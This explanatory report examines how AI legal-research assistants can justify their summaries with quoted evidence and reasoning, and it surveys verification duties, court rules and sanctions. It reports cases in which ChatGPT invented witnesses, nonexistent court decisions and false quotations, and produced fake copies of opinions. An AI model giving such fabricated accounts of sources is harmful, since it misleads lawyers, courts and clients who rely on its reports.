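# AI systems that justify their summaries to human decision-makers, with legal research as the main case

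## What does it mean for an assistant to justify a summary?

A decision-support system is a computer program that gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to choose drugs, banks to assess loans, and lawyers and judges to find out what the law is. Many newer systems are AI assistants that condense a large set of records into a summary, which is a short answer or account. An assistant justifies its summary when it also supplies evidence (passages from the sources) and reasoning (the steps from those passages to the conclusion). A reader can then judge whether the conclusion is right.

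Legal research is a good place to study how assistants justify summaries because lawyers and judges have to give reasons for their conclusions, and a reader can check most claims about the law against a published text. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual division of labour. A qualified person describes the situation, and the system suggests a course of action, with legal reasons so that the person understands what the suggestion implies.

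### The materials of legal research

A court case produces a record of filings, transcripts and orders. The case often ends in a written decision, in which the judge sets out the facts, the result and the reasons for it. Legal databases collect decisions and statutes and make them searchable. The best-known commercial ones are Westlaw and Lexis.

In countries whose law descends from England's, a court's decision is also a precedent, which courts follow or at least take as a guide in later, similar disputes. Lawyers use the word authority for any statute, decision or other source that a court must follow or may rely on. A trial court must follow the appeal court above it, and may rely on a foreign court's decision if it finds the decision persuasive. The only binding part of a decision is the holding, the point of law that the court decided in order to settle the dispute. The judge's passing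 remarks are not part of the holding. Later courts sometimes limit or overrule earlier decisions, so lawyers look each one up in a citator, a tool that shows how later courts have treated it.

Statutes are easier for a computer to process than court decisions. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues built their system, which checks whether police agencies may share personal data, using only statutes and regulations, partly because case law seldom has a single agreed wording. Someone has to read a decision and work out its holding, and two competent lawyers may word it differently.

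A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce new text piece by piece. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search fetches documents relevant to a question, and the language model then writes its answer from them. Researchers call a statement in such an answer grounded if its cited source supports it. A hallucination is a statement that is false or that its cited source does not support, though studies differ on exactly what counts.

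### One question and three answers

Suppose a landlord wants to end a lease because the tenant has paid the rent late twice in five months. The law in this example is invented. Section 12 of a Housing Act lets a landlord end a lease if the tenant is frequently late and the landlord suffers serious harm as a result, but the Act does not define "frequently". The appeal court has applied the word in two decisions. In *Alder v. Finch* it held that seven late payments in twelve months were frequent lateness. In *Birch v. Lowe* it held that two late payments in three months were not, and the judge remarked in passing that a tenant who had ignored written warnings might fare worse.

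An assistant could give its conclusion alone:

> The landlord probably may not end the lease.

It could add quoted passages:

> The landlord is probably not allowed to end the lease. Section 12 reads, "A landlord may end a lease if the tenant is frequently late in paying the rent and the landlord suffers serious harm as a result." According to *Alder v. Finch*, "Seven late payments in twelve months amount to frequent lateness." According to *Birch v. Lowe*, "Two late payments in three months do not amount to frequent lateness."

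Or it could give the same passages and then the steps that link them to the conclusion:

> The landlord probably may not end the lease. Section 12 requires both frequent lateness and serious harm. In *Birch v. Lowe*, two late payments in three months were not frequent lateness. This tenant also paid late twice, but over a longer period, so the case for frequent lateness is weaker. *Alder v. Finch* involved seven late payments and does not help the landlord. Since the first condition fails, the amount of harm does not matter. The answer could change if the tenant ignored written warnings, a point the judge in *Birch v. Lowe* mentioned but did not decide. It could also change if a later court overruled that decision, but the citator lists no such ruling.

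The quoted passages let a lawyer confirm that the sources exist and contain those words, but the lawyer still has to work out the connection, which is harder than it looks. Seven late payments in twelve months is 0.58 a month, and two in three months is 0.67, so the tenant who was not "frequently" late had the higher monthly rate. A lawyer who went by the rate would think that the two decisions conflict. Presumably the court cared about the total number of late payments or the length of the pattern, but neither quotation shows which. The reasoned answer avoids part of this difficulty. This tenant paid late as many times as the one in *Birch v. Lowe* and at a lower monthly rate, 0.4, so the comparison holds whether the court counts late payments or measures their rate. It could fail if the court cared about the length of the pattern, because five months is longer than three. A lawyer can see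 that weak point because the answer states the comparison. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes listing similar cases from explaining why one outcome was reached rather than another.

*JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a real counterpart to this example, a free online tool for landlords and tenants in Quebec. Article 1971 of Quebec's Civil Code allows a landlord to end a lease if the tenant frequently pays late and this causes "serious injury". It too leaves "frequently" undefined, so the tool shows users how judges have applied the word. Seven late payments in twelve months were enough in one decision, but two in three months were not enough in another. Even when a tenant was frequently late, some judges ended the lease and others ordered the tenant to pay on the first of the month from then on.

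### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a way of dividing arguments into parts that fits the reasoned answer well, because he took legal procedure as his model. He thought that the traditional division into premises and conclusion grouped together statements with quite different functions. Someone who challenges a claim may ask "What have you got to go on?", which facts can answer. The challenger may also ask "How do you get there?", and more facts will not help, because the same question arises about them. The reply has to be a general rule that permits the step from the facts to the claim. Toulmin called the facts data and the rule a warrant. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out all six parts of the scheme, which apply to the lease as follows.

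| Part | Its function | In the lease answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion to establish | The landlord may not end the lease |
| Data | The facts behind the claim | The tenant paid late twice in five months |
| Warrant | The rule that permits the step from data to claim | A tenant who is late no more often than the one in *Birch v. Lowe* is not frequently late, and a landlord cannot use section 12 without frequent lateness |
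| Backing | The grounds for accepting the warrant | The text of section 12 and the holding in *Birch v. Lowe* |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances that would defeat the claim | The tenant ignored written warnings, or a later court overruled *Birch v. Lowe* |

Evidence appears in two rows of this table. The landlord's rent ledger is data, while the statute and the decisions are backing. Toulmin compared the difference between data and warrants to the distinction courts draw between questions of fact and questions of law. A lawyer checks the data against the client's papers and the backing in a legal database.

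He also warned against drawing the line too sharply, since one sentence can serve both purposes. For example, readers can use the quotation from *Birch v. Lowe* as history, to learn what a court once decided about one tenant, or as precedent, to justify a conclusion about the next tenant. An assistant that only quotes the sentence has given the history. To use it as precedent, the assistant must also argue that the two tenants are alike in the respects that matter.

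Rebuttals are the easiest part to leave out, because an answer reads well without them, but they show the lawyer which facts are still worth finding out. Learning that the landlord never sent a written warning removes one way the conclusion could have failed, which Toulmin counted as a separate kind of support, but it does not by itself show that the lease must continue.

### Justification and causal explanation

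A justification gives reasons to think that a conclusion is right, while a causal explanation describes what made the system produce it. Suppose the assistant sided with the tenant because its training text contained far more advice for tenants than for landlords. The lawyer would want to know this, but the argument from *Birch v. Lowe* would be just as good. Even a complete account of the model's calculations would not give the lawyer a reason to put to a judge.

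Much writing on "explainable AI" is about what caused a system's output. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define an explanation as a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should show how far a given input influenced the result, so that an outsider can test, for example, whether race played a part in a criminal prosecution.

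Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that such explanations are the wrong thing to give someone a bank has refused credit. A typical one might list the applicant's age, 55, as contributing 40% towards the refusal. Górski points out that people expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and a chain of argument between them, not to disclose which neurons fired during the hearing. Górski also cites earlier studies in which lawyers saw texts with marks on the passages that had most influenced an AI classifier, and were unsure what to make of them.

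This seems right for the person deciding the case at hand, but it is less convincing for whoever decides whether to keep using the system. A lender could give impeccable reasons for refusing a loan when the actual cause was the applicant's race, and only a causal account would expose that. Górski concedes a related weakness, which is that language models can write justifications that seem convincing and also hallucinate. So a lawyer may need the justification to judge one answer, and the causal explanation to judge how far to trust later ones.

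Terminology varies. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on the limits of retrieval-augmented generation in law, uses "causal" for the chain of official acts that gave a rule its legal force, such as its enactment and later amendments. That chain is part of the justification, and in Toulmin's scheme it is backing.

### From MYCIN to the 2017 research survey

Programs that justify their advice have existed for about fifty years. Researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, using if-then rules that medical experts supplied. Its explanations began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was using, first as program code and by 1973 in English. Randall Davis later turned this command into WHY and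 added a second one, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the MYCIN program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. The program answered that the question would help determine the category of the organism, then listed three laboratory findings already established and the rule it was applying. Under that rule, if the infection was not caught in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displayed the rule that required the category. HOW worked in the opposite direction, showing the grounds for a finding. For one laboratory result MYCIN named the rule behind it, and for another it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

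These replies were both justifications and causal explanations, because the rules on the doctor's screen were the rules that the program had run. But they lacked backing, as Clancey describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. He discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule ruled out the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but had no record of the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The WHY command couldn't provide such a reason either, since the program interpreted it only as "Why do you want this information?" A doctor considering an exception to the rule would need to know the reason for it.

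Researchers in law needed programs that could argue both sides of a dispute. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) traces this work to HYPO (1991), Kevin Ashley's program for American trade secret law. HYPO built arguments by comparing a new dispute with past cases. Vincent Aleven's CATO (1997) extended the method to teach law students how to argue, and did not try to predict who would win.

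Research on AI safety has also considered what a system should report to people. Richard Mallah wrote the survey *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) for a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The survey mentions training systems to produce an answer together with a report that helps a human operator evaluate it. A short passage headed "Report Sufficiency" then discusses how much such a report should contain. It covers AI systems in general and does not mention law. According to the passage, all but the simplest systems handle far more data and make far more decisions than a person can read about, so designers need methods for reporting enough to inform people without overwhelming them.

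Mallah suggests that it might be enough to report the main factors in a decision and what would have had to be different for another outcome, though the best level of detail probably varies with the application. A system could report more when the risk or uncertainty is high. He also raises the possibility that a system built to give the most informative report may make less accurate decisions, and leaves open when that trade-off is worthwhile. Choosing the level of detail is easier if the report is a dialogue, because people can ask for more where they need it, provided that the system logged it. MYCIN had already done this on a small scale. During each consultation it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, and it used that record to answer WHY and HOW questions.

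## Why is a summary alone not enough for the person who decides?

In 2025 Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, New Mexico, took on the appeal of a man serving a life sentence for murder. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary," according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000.

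Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports from the court's order that ChatGPT had invented four witnesses, two of them police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions. The justices struck every brief in the appeal, so the lawyers have to start again, and a public defender now represents the client.

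*Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal* (Cole, 2026) reports that Aarons told the justices he had trusted ChatGPT because he had heard of doctors using AI for medical research. He also admitted that he "didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings", according to *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026). If each statement in the summary had come with a page and line of the transcript, he could have checked any one of them in about a minute, though he might still not have done so.

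### What people do with evidence and reasoning

The most obvious use of evidence is to catch errors. Someone who receives only a conclusion can accept it, reject it on instinct, or do the research again. "The landlord probably may not end the lease" reads the same whether the assistant found *Birch v. Lowe* or made it up. If the assistant also quotes the passage it relied on, the lawyer can look it up.

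Evidence makes errors easier to catch, but people who can check it often don't. Aarons, for example, had the transcript and filed the brief anyway. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users before acting. Most accounts did not mention checking, though some of these people may have checked without saying so.

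The person who decides may also need to give reasons to other people. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that society does not demand an explanation for every decision, because explanations take time. They say it usually does when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone else, somebody could act on the discovery of a mistake, and there is some reason to suspect one. Most court decisions meet the first two conditions, and the losing side often gives some reason to suspect a mistake.

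If a judge accepts a bare conclusion and writes the reasons afterwards, those reasons are a poor test of the conclusion, because a competent lawyer can find some support for either side of many disputes. For example, a judge could cite *Alder v. Finch* if told that the landlord wins, or *Birch v. Lowe* if told that the tenant wins.

Supplying reasons with a summary helps only if the decider examines them before adopting them. According to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*, Georgia prosecutor Deborah Leslie used AI to draft a trial court's order denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. The state's high court said the order contained "numerous fictitious or misattributed case citations", as quoted in Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026). The order looked like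 a reasoned decision, and the trial court issued it.

The losing party also needs reasons in order to contest the decision. A tenant who learns only that she was "frequently late" can do little except deny it. If she learns that the landlord relies on *Alder v. Finch*, she can answer that the tenant in that case paid late seven times and she did so twice. Reasons are not always necessary for a remedy. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of strict liability, under which someone injured by a badly designed product can recover money without asking how the manufacturer chose the design. Someone who loses a legal argument usually has no such injury to point to and can contest only the argument itself.

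Reasons serve this purpose only if the affected person knows about them and understands them. Aarons did not tell his client that the brief contained false statements. Many people have no lawyer. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A tenant who has never read a court decision would get little use from a list of them, although she could take the list to a legal aid clinic.

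Finally, a record of the evidence lets later reviewers find what went wrong. Georgia's Supreme Court noticed the false citations at oral argument in March 2026 and asked the state to explain them. It then vacated the order and sent the case back to the trial court, as Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports. If the order had contained only the words "motion denied", the justices would have had no citations to look up. In New Mexico, anyone could compare the brief with a separate record, the trial transcript. A record matters more when a reviewer could not easily reconstruct the evidence, for example when an assistant drew on thirty documents out of ten thousand.

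### When checking pays

Checking costs time, so it is worth asking when a sensible person would do it. Let q be the probability that a summary contains an error that matters, and L the loss if nobody catches it. Let c be the cost of a check, and d the chance that the check catches an error that is there. On average a check prevents a loss of q × d × L, so it pays when

q × d × L > c.

Suppose the landlord's lawyer in the lease example gets a wrong answer one time in ten (q = 0.1), acting on a wrong answer costs $10,000, and the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. These numbers are invented. If the lawyer acts on each answer without checking it, the expected loss is $1,000 per answer.

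| What the assistant supplies | What the lawyer does | c | d | Expected loss prevented (q × d × L) | Cost of check plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion alone | Repeats the research in four hours | $1,200 | 0.9 | $900 | $1,300 |
| Conclusion and quoted passages | Looks up the passages in 30 minutes | $150 | 0.5 | $500 | $650 |
| Conclusion, passages and reasoning | Looks up the passages and tests each step in 45 minutes | $225 | 0.7 | $700 | $525 |
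| Conclusion, passages and reasoning | Skims a persuasive argument in 10 minutes | $50 | 0.1 | $100 | $950 |

If the lawyer gets only the conclusion, skipping the check is the better choice, with an expected cost of $1,000 rather than $1,300. Repeating the research would be worthwhile only if the loss exceeded about $13,300. Quoted passages lower that threshold to $3,000 because they reduce the cost of checking, c, much more than the chance of catching an error, d. Testing the reasoning takes another 15 minutes but raises d enough to justify the time.

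The last row shows how the same material can do harm. A fluent argument may persuade the lawyer that a skim is enough, and a skim misses nine errors in ten. By the formula, skimming is still worth doing, but it is barely better than not checking and much worse than checking carefully. Experiments are needed to find out whether real readers behave more like the third row or the fourth.

The model also leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads the lawyer to reject a correct answer, and it treats d as a single number, although some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and ran automated checkers on them. Misrepresentations of what a source contains were the hardest errors to detect. They are probably also the hardest for a lawyer checking by hand. A lawyer can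 search the transcript for an invented police officer in seconds, but checking a false statement attributed to a real witness requires reading what the witness said.

It also matters whose loss L is. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because they risk sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputations if they don't. This is the same inequality, with the lawyer's own loss as L. But Aarons was fined $5,000, while his client is in prison for life. With q at 0.1 and d at 0.9, a lawyer who considered only the fine would spend at most $450 on checking, or an hour and a half at $300 an hour, which is little time for a murder trial. Sanctions narrow the gap between the lawyer's loss and the client's but have not closed it. Williams cites a public database that had logged more than 2,293 incidents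 of AI hallucination in court cases.

### The verification-value paradox

A lawyer who takes the duty to check seriously may find that the tool has saved no time. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any efficiency gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand. He concludes that the net value to lawyers, which is the efficiency gain minus the effort of verification, is often negligible.

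He gives two reasons why lawyers cannot skip the checking. Language models have no grasp of whether a statement is true, and a lawyer can see the question and the answer but not how the tool got from one to the other. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he links the two by arguing that "we need to see its working" because a model has no conception of reality.

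Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the paradox with research that would take a lawyer ten hours by hand. An AI tool returns an answer with 25 citations. The lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could take eight hours or more. If each citation takes 24 minutes to check, checking takes the full ten hours and the tool saves no time.

That figure depends heavily on what the tool supplies. If each citation came with the relevant passage and a link to it, and took five minutes to check, the lawyer would spend just over two hours checking and save nearly eight. Five minutes might not be enough to see whether the rest of the decision undercuts the passage, so the real saving would probably be smaller. A lawyer doing the research manually also has to read the decisions, so the tool saves only the searching and drafting.

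Yuvaraj himself presents the paradox as a hypothesis. A practising lawyer's critique, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that it rests on no new empirical evidence. The critique adds that firms adopt these tools for particular parts of their files, so a tool unsuitable for research may still be useful elsewhere. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) is more sympathetic but makes a compatible point, that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

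The argument that verification must grow as tools improve also has a gap. Yuvaraj argues that AI's mistakes do more harm as people trust it more, so the loss from a mistake (L) rises as the chance of one (q) falls. For the two to cancel out, L would have to double every time q halved, and it is hard to see why it would. But q may not be falling quickly for every task. Liu and colleagues found no consistent decline in false legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT.

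The paradox is most convincing when a lawyer has to check everything, and Williams describes several alternatives for when checking takes a lot of work. The lawyer can turn down the task or do it without the tool. She can split it up and give the tool only the parts where she knows how reliable it is and can check its work. She can verify everything, however much work that takes, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk, although that may leave her liable. Splitting the task seems the most promising, since it keeps the tool for the parts that are easy to check.

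### Errors that no review of the answer can find

The errors discussed so far are what Williams calls errors of commission, which are mistakes in what the answer contains, such as an invented case, a misquotation or a misstated holding. An error of omission occurs when the answer leaves out something relevant, such as a controlling decision or an important fact.

Suppose the appeal court had decided a third lease case, *Marsh v. Reed*, and held that two late payments in five months were frequent lateness because the tenant had ignored a written warning. The reasoned answer in the lease example would then be badly out of date, because it treats the effect of ignored warnings as undecided. A lawyer who looked up every quotation would still find all of them accurate. The citator might not list *Marsh v. Reed* as a problem either, because it need not have overruled *Birch v. Lowe*.

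Williams argues that lawyers cannot "even in principle" discharge their duty here by reviewing the output, because nothing in it indicates what is missing. The only way to find what is missing is to redo the tool's work. He cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's intermediate appeal court.

In the model, d is zero for an omission if the lawyer looks only at the answer, so checking the answer for omissions is never worthwhile, however large L is. If four errors in ten are omissions, even a perfect review of the text cannot raise the overall d above 0.6. The verification-value paradox is also hardest to escape for omissions. Links and quotations make it easier to check what the assistant found, but a lawyer who wants to know that nothing is missing has to search again.

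Williams's claim is slightly too strong. An experienced housing lawyer may notice that *Marsh v. Reed* is missing, though this depends on what the lawyer already knows. A lawyer can also spot some gaps in the reasoning, since an answer that discusses frequent lateness but not serious harm has visibly skipped one of the two conditions in section 12. If the assistant also listed the courts, dates and search terms it had covered, a lawyer might see that it never searched the last two years of appeal decisions. That would require the assistant to report on its search as well as its sources.

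### Could a track record replace reasons?

People rely on many things they cannot explain, and in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue against insisting that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors had good grounds for using both drugs because they had seen the results. London concluded that carefully measuring a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it reaches its answers, and that demanding explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate tool.

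The argument extends beyond drugs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced ones do not. As the risk of error falls and the doctor's time becomes more valuable, an explanation is less often worth the time it takes. In the checking model, this is the case of a low q and a high c. A track record also has an advantage over quoted evidence, because whoever scores the answers can count omissions.

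In litigation, each side must often hand over relevant documents, and there may be millions to sort. In technology-assisted review, software picks out the documents that seem relevant, and lawyers label a sample by hand to measure how well it did. If the sample contains 200 relevant documents and the software found 160 of them, its recall is 80%. Williams notes that courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Because courts rely on these measured rates, nobody has to justify the software's choice on each document.

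Williams gives three reasons this works: the software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample with reasonable effort, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so a measured rate is the right kind of evidence. He argues that none of these holds for generative AI, because each generated document is unique, reviewing an output can take as much work as producing it, and one invented case in a brief is a different sort of failure from missing 5% of relevant documents.

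Williams's point about uniqueness proves less than he suggests. Every patient is unique too, and drug trials still produce useful averages. He also wants researchers to measure how often tools fail at each legal task, which would be pointless if such rates meant nothing. Whether a rate is useful depends on how closely the new question resembles the ones in the test. He gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones. She can learn little about the second task from her experience with the first. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, whereas companies keep changing their AI models, sometimes without changing the name. The law changes as well, so an old test result can stop applying for either reason.

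A good track record for legal AI would therefore need tests on the same kind of task, with answers scored by experts, repeated whenever the tool or the law changed. Williams looked for this evidence and did not find it when he compared the existing research with what New York's court rules, judicial policies and bar association reports require of people who use AI. These documents call for error rates and independent testing. He argues that reliance requires knowing how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them in time. These correspond closely to q, L and d. The studies he reviewed measure how often particular tools made errors at one moment, but he found that they do not grade severity or measure how easily people detect the errors. The only exception he identifies is technology-assisted review.

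Williams found procedures such as training, checklists and mandatory human review instead of evidence. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm's written policy required its lawyers to independently verify AI output, but one of them still filed hallucinated material. Williams attributes this to the policy's failure to specify how much checking the tool and task required. That may be too generous to the lawyer, since even a brief look might have caught the problem. But he is right that lawyers have almost no data to help them decide how to divide their time between checking quotations, checking holdings and looking for missing cases.

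Even a tool with a well-measured error rate would not meet all of the decider's needs. A patient mainly wants a drug to work and rarely has to argue with anyone about why it did. But if a judge told a tenant facing eviction that the software is right 98 times in 100, she could not tell whether her case was one of the other two, and she would have no argument to answer. The error rate would still help the judge and the lawyers decide how carefully to check for errors, especially omissions, but they could not do so without the evidence and reasoning in her case.

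## What do courts and laws require?

Courts and bar associations govern lawyers and litigants, so their rules on AI-assisted research apply almost entirely to the people who use AI assistants. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on the companies that make them.

### American rules on checking

The American Bar Association (ABA) drafts model rules of professional conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. In July 2024, its ethics committee applied them to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is only advice, though state bars copy from it. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts may first test the tool on a smaller set, comparing its summaries with the contracts by hand. If they are accurate, she need not read every contract in the full set. Before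 filing anything in court, however, she must review the citations and analysis, and correct any misstatements of law or failure to include controlling authority.

In the contracts example, the lawyer gathers a small track record herself on the same task. The opinion is harder to defend where it suggests that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The Mississippi Bar repeated this word for word in its own opinion, and an article in the National Law Review calls the guidance wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that specialised research tools hallucinate too, so being designed for legal work is by itself a poor reason to check a tool less. Experience is a better reason, but only if it includes checking. A lawyer who has used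 a tool for a year without opening a cited decision knows very little about how often it is wrong.

Proportionate checking can also conflict with the rules on court filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal contentions. Suppose the tool in the lease example were wrong one time in fifty instead of one in ten. Looking up the quoted passages would then cost $150 and prevent an expected loss of only $100, so it would not be worthwhile under the checking model. A judge would not accept that calculation. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explained that citing a nonexistent case shows that the lawyer never read it, which itself violates Rule 11.

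New York's rule on AI, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) contains the full text. As a matter of policy, courts should not prohibit the use of AI in preparing court papers or require people to disclose it, because existing duties already apply to every submission. A model rule in an appendix requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper to review it carefully and make sure that it contains "no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Signing the paper certifies that this review took place.

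The model rule binds people only where a judge adopts it. Part 161 leaves each court free to have its own AI rule or none, and encourages those that want one to use the model. A notice that the New York State Unified Court System (2026) issued the day after Part 161 took effect presents the duty to review as part of Part 161 itself rather than of the model rule. The difference matters less in practice than it seems to, because a signature on any New York court paper already certifies that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument.

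The model rule is also narrow. In the lease example, a lawyer who wrongly cited *Birch v. Lowe* as a decision in the landlord's favour could argue that, because the case is real, her filing contained nothing "fabricated or fictitious". She would still be misleading the court, and older duties of honesty would apply. Florida's rule, which Black (2026) describes in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, is broader. It requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited" (wording as reproduced by the UNC Law Library). But "accurately cited" might mean only that the name, volume and page are correct.

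Omissions get less attention. The ABA's model rules require a lawyer to tell the court about a controlling decision against her client that the other side has not disclosed, but only if she knows of it. A lawyer whose assistant missed *Marsh v. Reed*, the decision on ignored warnings, would therefore not break that rule. She might breach her duty of competence, and Opinion 512 includes missing authority among the errors to correct. But the opinion calls for reviewing the assistant's answer, and Williams argues that this kind of check cannot reveal what is missing.

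### The English duty to use authoritative sources

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had put false material before a court after actual or suspected use of AI. The first involved a man who wanted a council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. His barrister cited a decision called *El Gendi*, which does not exist, under a citation number that belonged to a case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during such a review, whereas the Act uses the word "may". A reader can find the first error within a minute by looking up the citation number, but has to read the relevant section of the Act to find the second.

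The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, whether in court or in advice to a client. The sources they named were the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI.

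This guidance is more useful than a general instruction to verify because it identifies what counts as evidence, and a second answer from the same chatbot doesn't count. The duty is also wider than New York's model rule because it covers private advice as well as filings and concerns the accuracy of the research as a whole.

The High Court of Justice also told the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures", and warned that judges in later cases would ask whether they had. The court's powers range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. But the judges thought public criticism alone would rarely be enough of a response to fake material. By October 2026, a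 barrister's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases.

### How courts have enforced the duty

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers in a personal injury claim against an airline had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, the same amount the New Mexico justices imposed three years later for invented witnesses. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on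 a fake opinion.

In 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations to find out whether they were really a problem. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A case normally qualifies if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin also includes some decisions that discuss suspected AI use without confirming it. The count therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before a judge wrote about them.

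The quarterly figures have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. The fourth quarter has 117 so far and would end at about 200 at that pace. Part of that last drop is probably due to the delay before Charlotin learns of new decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The errors may instead have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Liu and colleagues' automated checkers had trouble with misdescribed sources. If judges and opponents have as much trouble, a shift from invented cases to misdescribed ones would reduce Charlotin's count even if the number of errors stayed the same.

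### What written policies achieved

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* began as a dispute over a lawyer's fees, and both sides filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. The city's lead lawyer, a partner in a Texas firm, had used research software built for lawyers, which her firm had acquired only about three months before the judge raised the problem. At the hearing she explained that the software covered the states where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When the judge expressed concern, she said the software was supposed to give regional results. She had also ignored her firm's written policy on verifying the software's output.

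The judge penalised the partner more severely because the policy showed that she knew the risk. The partner was fined $3,500 and barred from new appearances in that federal court for two years. The opposing lawyer, whose own firm had no AI policy, received the same ban and a $2,500 fine. She said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but the judge did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, she filed more nonexistent authorities in a bankruptcy court. Two local lawyers had allowed their signatures on the briefs without checking the citations, and the judge fined them $1,000 each and removed them from the case. Both clients lost their trial date and had to look for new lawyers.

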